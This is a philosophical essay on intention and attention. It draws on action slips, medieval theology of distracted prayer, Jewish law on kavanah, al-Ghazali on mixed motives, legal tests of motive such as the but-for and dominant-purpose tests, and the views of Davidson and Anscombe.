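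But some of Lhermitte's patients said they had thought he wanted them to use the objects. If that was their reason for drinking, they drank on purpose. Shallice and his colleagues therefore watched a patient while he was busy with unrelated tests, and reported in 1989 that he also used objects that happened to be nearby. This is harder to explain as an attempt to please the examiner.

Utilisation behaviour differs from a slip because it may not conflict with anything the person intended. The man at breakfast fails to do what he intended because of the juice, and he is annoyed when he notices. A patient who picks up a glass and drinks may have had no other plan, and so may have nothing to regret.

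### Did he pour it on purpose?

Many philosophers hold that an act is intentional because the agent's beliefs, desires and intentions guide it. Santiago Amaya thinks slips are a counterexample. In *Out of Habit*, he writes that a person who slips acts with an intention but inadvertently does something else. One of his examples is writing the wrong year on a cheque in early January. The person knows what year it is, but this belief does not guide what she writes.

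Amaya proposes that habit guides the action instead. According to Mylopoulos, he sees a habit as a disposition to carry out intentions in ways that have worked before, and acting from habit as a way of acting for reasons. The man at breakfast intentionally reaches for a carton, opens it and pours its contents into his bowl, although he ends up with something he did not intend. If Amaya is right, an act can be intentional without the guidance that the usual theories require.

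Mylopoulos accepts that these parts of the slip are intentional, and argues that this is because they depend on what the man intended. If he had wanted to eat a spoonful of cereal instead of pouring something on it, he would have moved differently. To explain how the intention has this effect, she uses the hierarchy that Mylopoulos and Pacherie (2019) describe in *Intentions*. A prior intention, such as the plan to have cereal before work, leads to an intention to pour the milk now, which activates motor representations that control the movement.

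Mylopoulos treats the motor representation as a schema with a fixed pattern and some blanks, including the force of the movement and its target. Selective attention fills in the target. At breakfast, the intention activates the right schema, but attention supplies the location of the juice. The intention therefore still guides the pouring, though badly, so the slip is not a counterexample to theories that require guidance by an intention.

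This is convincing for the juice but less so for a man who has just moved house and absent-mindedly drives to his old address. His intention to go home still has an effect, and he steers and brakes with his usual skill, but his belief about where he lives has no effect. Mylopoulos can say that a lapse of attention allowed the wrong schema to become active, but that only explains how the man's belief failed to guide him. Her reply therefore answers the claim that slips happen without guidance by intention, but not Amaya's claim about belief. Felix (2020), in *Intellectualism about Knowledge How and Slips*, likewise holds that a person who slips departs from her intention while her know-how still guides what she does.

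Whether the man poured on purpose depends on how the act is described. He poured something on his cereal on purpose, and if his wife asks why, he can say that he doesn't like it dry. But he didn't pour orange juice on it on purpose. If she asks why he did that, he will say he didn't know he was doing it, which Anscombe counts as one way of refusing the question. Pouring from that carton is harder to classify, because he aimed his hand at it and grasped it without fumbling, but thought it was the milk.

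Amaya (2015), in *The Argument from Slips*, treats slips in action as the counterpart of illusions in perception, and uses them against theories inspired by Wittgenstein. Anscombe, Wittgenstein's student, does at least allow for them. She imagines a man whose shopping list says butter but who comes home with margarine. The mistake is in what he did, so he can't correct it by changing the list. Similarly, the man at breakfast can't correct his mistake by deciding that he wanted juice.

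His annoyance is also evidence that his intention outlasted the lapse of attention. Norman argues that people can detect a slip only if some process compares what they did with what they intended. The man knows the colour in the bowl is wrong as soon as he notices it. If his intention had disappeared when his mind wandered, or changed to fit what his hand was doing, orange cereal would not have looked like an error.

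People can even be aware of a slip while they are making it. Sellen and Norman (1992), in *The Psychology of Slips*, quote someone who planned to lock the door without putting the chain on, but put it on anyway while thinking that this was not what they wanted to do. This is one anecdote, but Norman and Shallice's model allows for it, since a routine that has taken control continues until something actively stops it. The person was attending to the act and still did not intend it, so attending to the juice-pouring would not by itself have made it deliberate.

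### Blame for what never came to mind

Suppose the bowl is for the man's daughter, who is allergic to oranges, and the juice makes her ill. The American Law Institute's Model Penal Code of 1962, which influenced the criminal law of many US states, distinguishes four states of mind in which he might have poured it. He acted purposely if he wanted to make her ill, and knowingly if he was practically certain that the juice would do so. He was reckless if it occurred to him that he might have picked up the juice and he unjustifiably took the chance. He was negligent if he failed to notice a serious risk he should have noticed, and took far less care than a reasonable person would.

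An unnoticed slip can at most be negligent, because purpose, knowledge and recklessness all require the person to have had the harm or the risk in mind. Even if the slip is negligent, a moment's inattention may not be serious enough for a criminal conviction. Civil courts usually ask only whether someone took reasonable care, so a person may have to pay for harm they never thought of.

Some philosophers doubt that anyone deserves moral blame for such harm. Gideon Rosen and Michael Zimmerman argue that a person is to blame for an unwitting wrong only if it resulted from something he had earlier done knowing it was wrong. The father never decided to stop paying attention. The quarrel with his brother came to mind, and this need not have resulted from any earlier wrongdoing. On this argument he is blameless, however ill his daughter becomes.

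The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart took the opposite side, arguing that it can be fair to hold a person responsible for carelessness if he had the normal capacity to take care and a fair opportunity to use it. Denis Buehler's *Flexible Occurrent Control* describes what that capacity might be. People adjust how much control they have over an act while doing it by moving their attention, often as they choose. A walker, for example, can watch the road or concentrate on a phone conversation. Buehler regards this as a skill and thinks it is central to the rules against negligence. The father had this skill, and a glance at the carton would have prevented his slip.

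But the father would have had to think of glancing at the carton. In Norman and Shallice's model, dangerous situations require the supervisory system, but during a lapse that system is occupied with something else. He was able to look, but it is much less clear that he could have remembered to at that moment.

Angela Smith argues that a person can also be blamed because forgetting something, such as a close friend's birthday, can show how little he cares about it. This is sometimes true, but the diary studies give little reason to read slips this way, since people slip most in familiar surroundings, with practised movements and similar objects. A devoted father is in those conditions when he pours breakfast.

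Reason concluded from his research that error-provoking situations matter more than error-prone people. He did find that some people are more prone to slips than others, and that this tendency lasts for at least 16 months and is apparent to their spouses. Both findings suggest looking for the father's fault in what he failed to do before that morning. If he knew about the allergy and knew that he was absent-minded in the mornings, he could have moved the juice to another shelf on any evening for months. It may never have occurred to him to do so, but that is a weaker excuse for not moving the juice than for not glancing at it, because he had months to think of the first and half a second to think of the second.

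## A prayer said while the mind wanders

If the father had been saying his morning prayers instead of pouring breakfast, thinking about the quarrel with his brother might not have caused any visible mistake. People can say a familiar prayer correctly to the end while thinking about something else. It is less clear whether such a person has prayed. If his religion obliges him to pray and he hasn't, he has to start again.

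*Attentio infima* (Dubouclez, 2024) quotes a case from a dictionary of moral problems by the French casuist Jean Pontas. Alexis, a clergyman, has to recite daily prayers from his breviary. He begins with the intention of praising God, but his mind then wanders for long stretches in which he attends neither to God nor to the words. Pontas held that Alexis need not repeat anything, as long as he did not let his mind wander on purpose. Otherwise, Pontas added, most prayers would be worthless, because people can hardly get through one Our Father without distraction. The preacher Bernardino de Busti told of promising his mule to a peasant if the man could do so, but the peasant stopped partway through to ask whether he would get the saddle too.

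Church lawyers had argued about this since 1215, when the Fourth Lateran Council told the clergy to celebrate the daily office with diligence and devotion. Henry of Segusio took the demand for devotion as advice rather than a command, and a commentator in 1326 wrote that it is enough to serve with the lips while the heart turns elsewhere. But this leniency leaves little difference between someone who prays without thinking and someone who doesn't pray at all.

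### The force of the first intention

Pontas took his answer from Thomas Aquinas, who wrote the *Summa Theologiae* in the thirteenth century. In CCEL's *Whether attention is a necessary condition of prayer*, a translation of II-II, question 83, article 13, Aquinas distinguishes three effects of prayer. It earns merit, as does every act that comes from charity (the love of God). It can obtain what the person asks for. And it immediately refreshes the mind. Only the refreshment depends on attention. The other two effects require an intention, but the one with which someone begins to pray is enough, because its force extends to the whole prayer.

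On this account, Alexis loses something by being distracted, but he has still prayed. The division is sensible. Refreshment is a change in his mind during the prayer, so it depends on what his mind is doing at the time, whereas his recitation is a request to God because of what he set out to do.

Aquinas also distinguishes kinds of attention by their targets. A person can attend to the words, so as not to get them wrong, to their meaning, or to God and the thing he is praying for. He considers attention to God the most necessary, and says that even uneducated people are capable of it. Sometimes it is so strong that a person forgets everything else, presumably including the words. Inattention to the words can therefore result from close attention to God.

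Aquinas says that letting one's mind wander on purpose during prayer, unlike doing so unintentionally, is a sin that keeps the prayer from bearing fruit. Durand of Saint-Pourçain, a generation or so later, was more lenient. According to Dubouclez, he thought deliberate wandering only a minor sin if it stayed in the mind, but a grave one if the person took up an outward activity incompatible with attending to the prayer, such as painting or writing. Francisco Suárez, a Spanish Jesuit who wrote around 1600, disagreed. He required a person to begin with the resolve to be attentive and not to abandon that resolve through wilful neglect. Suárez therefore counts attention among the things a person must intend when praying, even though the person will often fail to achieve it.

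Aquinas directly addresses the argument for merging attention and intention when he discusses baptism in III, question 64, article 8 (translated in CCEL's *Whether the minister's intention is required for the validity of a sacrament*). People also wash with water to get clean, for their health or for fun, so he argues that the intention of the person performing the rite makes the washing a baptism. He then considers the objection that a man cannot intend what he does not attend to, so a baptism should be invalid when the priest is thinking of something else, as sometimes happens. William James's remark about volition would lead to the same conclusion.

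Aquinas replies that the distracted priest has no "actual" intention but does have a "habitual" one. When he went to baptise the child, he intended to do what the Church does, and the baptism is valid because of that intention. The priest should try to keep his mind on the rite, but he cannot fully control this, since people who want to concentrate find themselves thinking of other things. His motive does not affect whether the baptism is valid, but it does affect merit, which requires charity. The Muslim theologian al-Ghazali examined how mixed motives affect merit.

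Elsewhere in the *Summa*, Aquinas supports his view with the example of a traveller, who need not think of his destination at every step. Penner (2018), in *Four Kinds of Intention*, finds the example persuasive within limits, and it is hard to disagree. If intending required attending, a man walking to Rome would stop intending to go there whenever he thought about something else. But the example shows only that he need not keep the end in mind, and leaves open what does make each step a step towards Rome.

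### Actual, virtual and habitual intention

Later theologians answered by dividing intentions into kinds. Penner quotes a story from an 1895 textbook by Charles Coppens, in which a father sends his boy to help a family in distress. The table lists the stages of the boy's errand.

| Kind of intention | Is he thinking of the errand? | Does the intention affect what he does? | What he is doing |
|---|---|---|---|
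| Actual | Yes | Yes | Setting out to help the family |
| Virtual | No | Yes | Walking the right way while he thinks of other things |
| Habitual | No | No | Spending hours at a friend's house, without having given up the errand |

"Virtual" here comes from the Latin *virtus*, meaning force or power, and does not mean "almost" or "simulated". Penner draws five conditions for a virtual intention from Suárez's account: (1) the agent actually intended the end at some earlier time; (2) she no longer actually intends it, because she is not thinking of it; (3) she has not taken the intention back; (4) some force from it remains; and (5) that force produces what she is doing now. The last condition matters because a person has many unrevoked intentions at any moment, and most of them have nothing to do with what she is doing.

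Aquinas used the words "actual", "virtual" and "habitual" inconsistently, and Suárez complained about it. The three-way division came later, when John Duns Scotus objected that people usually contrasted only actual and habitual intention, and added virtual intention as a separate kind. Suárez discussed a fourth kind, interpretative intention, but gave several incompatible accounts of it. Because they used "habitual" differently, Aquinas and Suárez seem to contradict each other about the distracted priest when they do not. Aquinas wrote that a habitual intention is enough for a valid sacrament, and Suárez wrote that it is not. But the priest's first intention is still moving him through the rite, so Suárez would call it virtual, and he accepted that a virtual intention is enough.

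### One Hebrew phrase for two ideas

In Jewish law, the word *kavanah* covers both intention and attention. A related verb appears in the Mishnah, the collection of rabbinic law compiled around 200 CE, in a ruling on the Shema, verses of the Torah that Jews must recite every morning and evening. If a man is reading the Torah and has reached those verses when the time to recite them arrives, he has fulfilled his obligation if he "directed his heart", as Posen Library's *Mishnah Berakhot* translates the phrase, and not otherwise. Strauch Schick's *Shofar and Intention in the Performance of Mizvot* (2023) translates the same words as "put his mind to it", which sounds more like attention.

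She sets this case beside one about the ram's horn, or shofar, which Jews are obliged to hear at the New Year. A man passing behind a synagogue hears the horn, and again he has done his duty only if he directed his heart, so two people can hear the same blast and only one of them fulfil the obligation. *Mishnayos Rosh Hashanah Perek 3 Mishnah 7* translates the condition as having focused his heart, and adds the explanation "i.e. his intent, to fulfill his obligation". That explanation is not in the Hebrew, and the rabbis of the Talmud argued over whether the text implies it.

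Rava, a Babylonian rabbi of the fourth century, held that commandments do not require intention. Hadran's *Rosh Hashanah 28* explains that, on this view, a man forced to eat unleavened bread at Passover has done his duty, as has a man who blows the ram's horn to make music. The Mishnah seems to refute Rava. According to Daat Emet, the man in the Mishnah's first case is reading the verses merely as part of the text, so he must lack the intention to fulfil the commandment.

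The Talmud answers both cases on Rava's behalf. The man with the Torah was only checking the text for errors, and "directed his heart" means that he went on to read it properly. The passer-by thought he had heard a donkey, and he only needed to recognize the sound as a horn. On these readings, the phrase refers to something closer to attention, or at least to taking in what one is reading or hearing, and not to an intention to obey.

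Later commentators used the same distinction to reconcile two of Rava's rulings. He held that commandments do not require *kavanah*, yet he accepted the view that the first verse of the Shema requires "*kavanah* of the heart". The commentators took the *kavanah* of the first verse to be attention to the meaning of the words, so Rava can require attention there without requiring intention. Aquinas, by contrast, accepts a prayer if the intention continues after attention has lapsed.

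A later code contradicts Rava. Under *Section 589 The Individuals who are Fit to Sound the Shofar*, a man who sounds the horn for practice has not fulfilled the commandment, and neither has anyone who hears him, even if the listener intended to fulfill it. Earlier, in the Talmud, Rabbi Zeira asks a man to sound the horn with the intention of doing so on Rabbi Zeira's behalf (Sefaria's *Rosh Hashanah 29*). The reasoning resembles Aquinas's about washing, since people blow horns for many purposes and the sound alone does not determine which.

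Concentration cannot make up for a missing intention. Suppose a passer-by recognises the blast, stops and listens with pleasure to every note, but means to do his duty an hour later at his own synagogue. He is attending to the sound that the law requires him to hear, yet under the later code he has not fulfilled the commandment. Aquinas's priest has the intention without the attention, and the baptism he performs is valid. These rulings show that two traditions found a use for the distinction, but they are about what counts, so they are not evidence about how the mind works. One of the traditions had a single word for both ideas, and Latin was not much clearer, since Suárez noted that people also used *intentio* for the attention of the mind, as Locke later used "intention" in English.

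### What is left when the thought has gone

If a virtual intention still moves the priest while he thinks of his dinner, something in him must be doing the moving. In an early work, Aquinas compared prayer to throwing a stone. The force the thrower gives the stone keeps it moving after his act is over. This explains how an effect can outlast its cause, but a stone cannot steer or stop when the thrower changes his mind, whereas a traveller deep in thought will still walk round a fallen tree, and a priest who changes his mind can stop.

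Richard of Middleton, a thirteenth-century theologian, suggested that the act of will leaves an impression in the power that moves the body. Suárez could not see how a decision could produce a physical quality in a person's limbs. He preferred to say that the powers that carry out the act stay engaged, with one action prompting the next. He also recognised that this explanation fails when the activity stops. A doctor who has decided to make a medicine to cure his patients may sleep, then collect herbs in the morning without thinking of the patients. His powers cannot have stayed engaged overnight, so Suárez elsewhere appealed to memory.

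A simpler account is that the intention itself remains while the mind turns to other things, as McDowell says of the woman crossing the street. Suárez's predecessor Gabriel Biel ruled this out because he thought the will cannot act without a simultaneous thought of its object. Anyone who rejects that premise does not need a separate leftover force. Norman and Shallice's high-level schemas are a modern candidate for such a force. They would explain how a man can finish a psalm while thinking about his brother, though Norman and Shallice did not propose them to settle what counts as prayer.

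### Telling a virtual intention from a habit

A sceptic's suspicion that "virtual intention" is only a dignified name for habit needs two answers, because "habit" has two meanings. Theologians call an intention habitual when a person formed it and never withdrew it, but it has no influence on what he is doing. EWTN's *On the Intention Required in the Minister of the Sacraments* gives the example of someone drunk or hypnotised. It also mentions a looser use of the term, for the ease that comes from repeating an act, which is what most people now mean by habit.

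Suárez distinguishes virtual from habitual intention by whether the earlier intention helps cause the act. He imagines someone who offers all the day's work to God in the morning and then works without thinking of the offering again. If nothing from the morning influences her work, she acts as she would have without the offering, and her intention is merely habitual. This suggests testing whether the act would have happened without the earlier intention. Alexis would not have opened his breviary if he had not meant to say his prayers, so his intention is virtual. A driver who means to stop at a shop but follows her usual route past it has only a habitual intention to stop.

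The test is less useful for separating intention from habit in the everyday sense. Practice explains how Alexis gets from one word of a psalm to the next, while his intention explains why he is saying this psalm now. But habit could also explain why he is saying it now. Suppose he has recited his prayers at the six o'clock bell every morning for thirty years, and the bell alone would be enough to start him. Today he also meant to pray. He would have said the same words without that intention, so we cannot use the test to determine whether his intention or the bell produced them.

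The Spanish canonist Martín de Azpilcueta proposed finding out whether a man intends to pray by asking him. If he takes up his breviary and would answer that he means to say his prayers, that is enough, even if he never put the intention into words. This test comes close to Anscombe's question "Why?", which she posed four centuries later. Suárez objected that the answer shows only a habitual intention, because what a man would say if asked is uncertain evidence unless an actual decision lies behind it. He has a point, since the man might form the intention on hearing the question, or work out the answer from the book in his hand.

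But Suárez's own requirement is too strict for a general account of doing things on purpose. Searle's pacing man never decided to pace, so he has no virtual intention, yet he paces intentionally. Virtual intention explains only how an act that began deliberately can remain deliberate while the mind wanders.

Suárez also gave attention a larger role than the word "virtual" suggests. He thought that even the distracted priest must pay some attention to his outward actions, though too little for him to notice or remember. His proof was that the actions continue, but the attention was supposed to explain that very fact, so the argument is nearly circular. His conclusion is still plausible because much of attention is automatic. The case of the wandering mind therefore supports the claim that an intention can govern an act while the agent thinks about something other than his goal, but it does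 not show that anyone can say a prayer with no attention to it at all.

A better sign of a virtual intention is how a person responds when something goes wrong. Suppose two pages of the breviary stick together and Alexis skips a psalm. If he is acting only from habit, he may carry on smoothly from the new page. If he is still trying to say the whole office, he will turn back once he notices. Smooth adjustment alone proves little, since James Reason expertly adjusted his movements to handle cat food while putting it in the teapot by mistake. The correction has to serve what the person set out to do, as turning back for the psalm does.

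## A gift made from two motives

A person can also do one thing for two reasons. Suppose a man's cousin has fallen behind on her rent and asks him for money, and he gives it to her. He may have done it because she is family, because he pities her, or for both reasons. He knows what he is doing and is paying attention, so the difficulties about slips and distracted prayers don't arise. But his reasons for giving may matter in his religion, and in other cases a person's reasons may matter in court.

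Al-Ghazali discussed almost the same case around 1100, in the thirty-seventh book of his *Revival of the Religious Sciences*, translated as *Al-Ghazali on Intention, Sincerity and Truthfulness* (2014). The Iranian scholar Fayd Kashani reworked the *Revival* in the seventeenth century. A translated excerpt from his version, *On Intention* (2018), lists four ways motives can lie behind an act and gives examples of each.

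### Four ways for motives to combine

On al-Ghazali's account, every voluntary act requires knowledge, will and strength. A sick man may see food and know that it would do him good, yet have no appetite for it. Another may be hungry but unable to move. Intention comes between knowledge and strength. It means being moved towards what one believes will serve one's purpose, so it includes the motive. If we separate the two, the man with the poor cousin has one intention, to give her the money, and one or more motives for giving it.

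In the simplest type, an act has a single motive. A man who runs from a wild animal wants only to escape. In the type that Fayd Kashani calls agreement, there are two motives and each would be enough. A man helps a poor relative, but he would also have helped a rich relative or a poor stranger. His motives are like two strong men who carry a load together although either could carry it alone. In cooperation, neither motive is enough. The man gives to a poor relative but would turn away a rich relative or a poor stranger, just as two weak men can lift together what neither could lift alone. In helping, one motive is enough and the other only makes the act easier. Fayd Kashani's example is someone who regularly gives to charity and finds it easier when people are watching. He would have given without them, and he would not have given merely to show off.

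To make the differences easier to see, suppose each motive has a numerical strength, and the man gives if the strengths add up to at least 10. We can then ask whether he would have given without a particular motive, and whether he would have given from that motive alone.

| Type | Kinship | Pity | Gives without kinship? | Gives without pity? | Gives from kinship alone? | Gives from pity alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
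| Single motive | 12 | 0 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Agreement | 12 | 11 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cooperation | 6 | 7 | No | No | No | No |
| Helping | 12 | 3 | No | Yes | Yes | No |

In agreement, he would still have given out of pity without kinship, and out of kinship without pity, so neither motive is decisive under the test of taking a motive away. But if a motive mattered only when its absence would have changed the outcome, the man with the most reason to give would have given for no reason. The test of leaving a motive on its own works better here, because either motive alone would have led him to give. It fails in cooperation, where he would have given only if he had both.

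With only two motives, these tests are equivalent. Taking away kinship leaves only pity, so kinship is decisive exactly when pity is not enough. With more motives, the tests are no longer equivalent. Suppose kinship, pity and a wish for praise each have a strength of 6. Any two of them add up to 12, so he would still give if any one were missing, but none would be enough alone. None of the three passes either test.

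The legal theorist Richard Wright developed a better test for such cases from H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré's work on causation. A factor is a cause if it is a necessary part of some set of actual factors that would together have been enough to produce the effect. In agreement, each motive passes because it would have been enough by itself. Both motives in cooperation also pass, as do all three of the sixes. In helping, the weak motive fails because any set that includes it and is strong enough would be strong enough without it.

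The table has the same answers for a helping motive as for a single motive, so it doesn't distinguish a pity of 3 from no pity. But a helping motive may affect how the man gives, even if it doesn't affect whether he gives. Perhaps he would have given any relative £40, and gives his cousin £50 because he pities her for being poor.

Using numbers also assumes that the strengths of motives can be added together, which may be false. A man who refuses rich relatives and poor strangers may feel no pull from kinship itself, but may pity people more when he has known them since childhood. He would behave as he would if two motives cooperated, but he would have only one, pity, which kinship strengthens.

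It is also hard for anyone to tell which type he belongs to. Fayd Kashani has the giver imagine how he would treat other people who asked, but most of us imagine ourselves being generous. Occasionally a change in circumstances provides a real test. *The Book of Constructive Virtues*, an abridged English version of part of the *Revival*, tells of a pious man who prayed in the front row of a mosque for thirty years. One day he had to pray in the second row, felt ashamed in front of the others, and realised that he had liked being seen at the front. This was less damning than he seems to have thought, because he still prayed that day. He did not need an audience to pray, though he may have needed one to pray in the front row.

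Al-Ghazali had a practical reason to care about this, because he held that an act takes its moral value from its motive. Mixed motives can all be good. Someone who sits in a mosque can hope to be near God, wait for the next prayer and keep out of trouble, and each good purpose adds to his reward. The harm comes from mixing a worldly aim into worship, for example by fasting partly for one's health, or giving to a beggar partly so that he won't ask again. An unmixed motive can also be bad, as when someone acts purely to show off. And a good motive can't redeem a wrong act, such as feeding a beggar with somebody else's food. In all these cases the person acts deliberately, and only the worth of the act is in question.

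### Three legal tests

Courts face the same problem when someone acts for both a lawful reason and one the law forbids. They have dealt with it in at least three ways.

One test is whether the act would have happened without the forbidden reason. In *Gross v. FBL Financial Services* (2009), an insurance company had moved Jack Gross, who was 54, to a lesser job and given many of his duties to a younger woman he had once supervised. The company said it was restructuring. The trial judge told the jury to find for Gross if his age had played a part in the decision, and it found for him. An appeals court ordered a new trial because it thought this instruction favoured Gross too much. The US Supreme Court then set aside the appeals court's ruling by five votes to four and adopted a stricter test. Federal law forbids an employer to treat someone worse "because of" age, and the majority held that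 the employee must therefore prove he would have kept his position if he had been younger.

This test checks whether the act would still have happened without a given motive, and it fails when either motive would have been enough by itself. If a dismissal required a motive of strength 10, and prejudice had a strength of 12 and restructuring 11, the employee would lose his case because restructuring alone would have led to his dismissal. An employer with a good excuse thus gets away with a prejudice that would also have been enough by itself. The test works when the two motives were enough only together, because the act would not have happened without either one. An act can have several but-for causes, so an employee claiming age discrimination does not have to show that age was the only one.

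A second way is to ask whether the forbidden reason was a motivating factor. Congress made this the test for sex discrimination, among other kinds, in 1991. In *Desert Palace v. Costa* (2003), a Las Vegas casino had dismissed Catharina Costa, the only woman in her job, after a scuffle with a male colleague. The colleague, who had a cleaner record, got a five-day suspension. The jury found that her sex was a motivating factor, and the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the verdict, ruling that she did not need direct evidence of the motive, such as a manager's remark.

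This test covers both motives in cases of agreement and cooperation. It covers a helping motive only if making a decision easier counts as motivating it. The but-for question comes up again at a later stage, where the employer has the burden of proof. If the employer proves that it would have done the same anyway, it still broke the law, but it does not have to pay damages or take the employee back.

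The third way is to look for the dominant purpose. In *Waugh v. British Railways Board* (1979), a widow whose husband had died in a train collision asked for the railway's internal report on the accident. The Board had ordered the report both to make the railway safer and to prepare its lawyers for a claim. The House of Lords held that a party may keep a document secret on the ground that it was written for litigation only if that was its dominant purpose. It found that the two purposes had equal weight, so the widow got the report.

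A motive is dominant if it outranks the others, even if it could not have produced the act alone or the act would have happened without it. In the table's example of cooperation, pity (7) outranks kinship (6) and would be the man's primary motive, but he would not have given his cousin the rent out of pity alone. In the example of agreement, kinship outranks pity by one point, but he would have given her the rent without it. So a court that looks for the dominant purpose and one that uses the but-for test can reach different results on the same facts.

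The choice between these tests depends largely on the law's purpose and who should bear the risk when the evidence is unclear. None of the three disputes was about whether someone had acted deliberately. The insurance company, for example, reassigned Gross on purpose, whatever its reasons were.

### Davidson and the word "because"

The discussion so far has treated motives as causes that may or may not be strong enough to produce a gift. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, many philosophers in the early 1960s would have objected. They thought that a reason could not cause anything, and that even when someone knelt because he had decided to propose, his decision did not cause him to kneel. Davidson did the most to overturn this consensus, with his 1963 paper "Actions, Reasons, and Causes".

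*Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"* (Speaks, 2004) divides Davidson's view into two claims. The first is that a reason consists of a primary reason, which is a desire paired with a belief. The man with the poor cousin has one because he wants to help the poor and believes that giving her this money would do so. If he also wants to stand by his family and believes that the gift would do that, he has another. In conversation, he needs to mention only the desire or the belief. For example, "She's my cousin" states the belief and leaves the desire implied.

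Davidson called a pairing of this kind "primary" because he thought any other explanation by reasons depends on one, and that we don't understand the explanation until we can see what the pairing is. The word doesn't describe a reason's strength, so a man with three motives for one gift can have three equally primary reasons for giving it, even if some are weaker than others.

The second claim is that the reason for which someone acts is a cause of the act. Suppose the man wants to help the poor and knows that his cousin is poor, but he gives her the money only because he wants to do his duty by his family. Both pairs of desire and belief make the gift reasonable, but he acted on only one. Davidson asked what the difference could be, if not that one pair caused the gift and the other did not. His opponents said that a reason explains an act by placing it in a pattern or a context, but the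 reason the man didn't act on does that just as well.

As Speaks points out, the argument depends on there being no real alternative. *Actions, Reasons, and Motivational Strength* challenges this assumption. It argues that a causal theorist can explain why a person acts on one reason rather than another only by adding that some reasons are stronger motives than others. A philosopher who denies that reasons are causes can make the same addition, so the example would no longer favour Davidson.

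This reply works best when the strongest motive prevails over the others, and is less convincing when the motives favour the same act. Imagine two men who each feel kinship with a strength of 12 and pity with a strength of 11. One gives from both motives. The other gives from kinship alone, though pity would have moved him if kinship had not. The strengths and the answers to both tests are the same for each man, but it is natural to think that only the first gave partly out of pity. Davidson can explain the difference by saying that pity was a cause of one gift and not of the other, but he cannot say how to detect it, and a sceptic may doubt that there is always a difference to detect.

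The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson* presents Davidson's argument as depending on the claim that we have many reasons for what we do, but only one of them is the reason we do it. Mixed motives show that "only one" is too strong. Davidson's argument allows two primary reasons to cause a gift together, as they do in cooperation.

An older objection was that a reason is too closely connected with an act to be its cause, because stating the reason redescribes the act. If he gave out of pity, his giving was an act of pity, so there seems to be only one event, and causation needs two. Davidson replied that we redescribe events by their causes all the time. A patient can describe his pain as the pain caused by the dentist's drilling, but the pain and the drilling are still different things. This reply is sound, but it shows only that a reason could be a cause, and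 the argument from "because" is still needed to show that it is one.

*Reasons for Action* (2011) raises a different worry, that Davidson's answer makes it hard to find a place for the agent's own reasons in the explanation. If someone asks the man why he gave, he will probably talk about his cousin's rent and may never mention a desire. Davidson could answer that the rent would not have moved him to give unless he wanted something that bore on it. But then the rent is his reason and the desire is what made it matter to him, and calling the pair "the reason" obscures that difference.

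Davidson's account states only what acting for a reason requires, because a desire and a belief can also cause a movement that is not intentional, as in his example of a climber. In 1963 he thought that saying the man gave with the intention of relieving poverty only redescribed the gift by its primary reason, without naming any further state of mind. By 1978, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he thought this view left out intentions to do something later, which a person can have before there is any act to redescribe.

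### Anscombe's three kinds of motive

Anscombe denied that motives are causes, but thought that philosophers had separated them too sharply from intentions. She divided motives into three kinds and identified only one with intention.

With a backward-looking motive, the ground for acting is something that has happened or is happening now. Anscombe's examples include revenge, gratitude, remorse and pity. An interpretative motive, such as friendship, puts the act in a certain light without reference to a particular event behind it. A forward-looking motive is something the agent hopes to bring about, and Anscombe says that this is simply an intention.

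Her reason is that only a forward-looking motive gives an aim beyond the act. When a man kills his brother's murderer in revenge, the killing is itself the revenge, not a means to a further result such as an inheritance, even if he says he did it "in order to get revenge". If someone asks him why he did it, he will cite his brother's death, which has already happened and so can't be what he was trying to achieve. A man who says he killed "so that I would inherit" names a future result that he was trying to bring about.

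A person who takes revenge and a person who is startled both explain what they did by something that came before, so she still had to explain why revenge is a motive and being startled is only a mental cause. Her answer is that backward-looking motives involve ideas of good and harm. To act from gratitude, a person must think that someone has done him good and that he is doing some good in return. If he learns that the favour never took place, he no longer has that reason to act. A person who jumped at a noise doesn't have to think of the noise or the jump as good or bad for anyone.

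Neither of the man's motives for the gift is an intention, since pity is a backward-looking motive on Anscombe's list and kinship is most like friendship. To learn what he was aiming at, we have to ask him. He may say that he gave his cousin the money so that she could stay in her flat, or so that his aunt would stop telephoning. Either aim could go with either motive. Al-Ghazali's charitable man, by contrast, gives partly for praise. That motive is forward-looking, so Anscombe would count it as a further intention with which he gives.

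### What the man did on purpose

The best argument that the man's primary motive makes his gift intentional starts from the difference between a gift and money that falls out of a pocket. The giver sees something in favour of giving, and this moves him. Without anything to move him, there would be no gift, or only a twitch of the hand. When he has several motives, the weaker ones may have contributed nothing, as in Davidson's example of the idle reason, so it makes sense to say that the strongest one makes the gift intentional.

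An act can be intentional without having a strongest motive. If the numbers for cooperation were 7 and 7, the man would have no primary motive, but he would give his money just as deliberately. The Railways Board likewise had no dominant purpose, yet it commissioned its report on purpose. These cases still allow the weaker claim that an intentional act needs some motive, though this is true of idle doodling only if we count wanting to doodle as a motive. Nor is having a motive enough to make an act intentional. William James's man may have gone to bed partly because he disliked the thought of dinner, without going to bed on purpose.

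The rival claim is that a motive determines only the description under which an act is intentional. A version of Anscombe's poisoned-water case can support this. In the full story, which God and the Good Life's *Anscombe's Intention* retells, the people in the house lead a murderous regime, and the poisoner hopes better men will replace them. Suppose one man pumps the water to bring that about, and another pumps it because one of the leaders killed his brother. Both poison the household on purpose, but only the first is trying to change the government, and only the second is taking revenge.

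The US Supreme Court considered a real example in a tax case, *Commissioner v. Duberstein* (1960). A businessman named Berman had given a Cadillac to Duberstein, who had passed him the names of useful customers. Duberstein did not declare the car as income, because gifts are not taxable. The Court held that whether it was a gift depended on Berman's dominant reason for giving it, and let stand a finding that it was payment for past help or an encouragement to give more. Nobody doubted that Berman had handed over the car on purpose, but his motive decided whether he had given a present or paid for a service.

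This claim is much closer to the truth, but it is too broad. The man intentionally hands £50 to his cousin whatever his motive is, and we can know that he does so before we know why. His motives bear only on further descriptions of what he is doing, such as relieving the poor or buying his aunt's silence. Some motives don't supply a further description. "Out of family feeling" describes the spirit in which he gave, not something else he was trying to do. And if he gave only from kinship, knowing that the money would relieve her poverty, his motive does not settle whether he relieved it intentionally. That depends on whether effects that a person foresees but does not pursue count as intentional.

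The motives' relative weight matters little here too. In cooperation, pity outweighs kinship by 7 to 6, but the man is both helping someone poor and standing by his family on purpose. Even if pity is the weaker motive, it explains the extra £10 if it makes him give £50 instead of £40. Courts and religions have their own reasons for ranking motives, but to know what someone did on purpose, it is usually more useful to ask what each motive led him to do.

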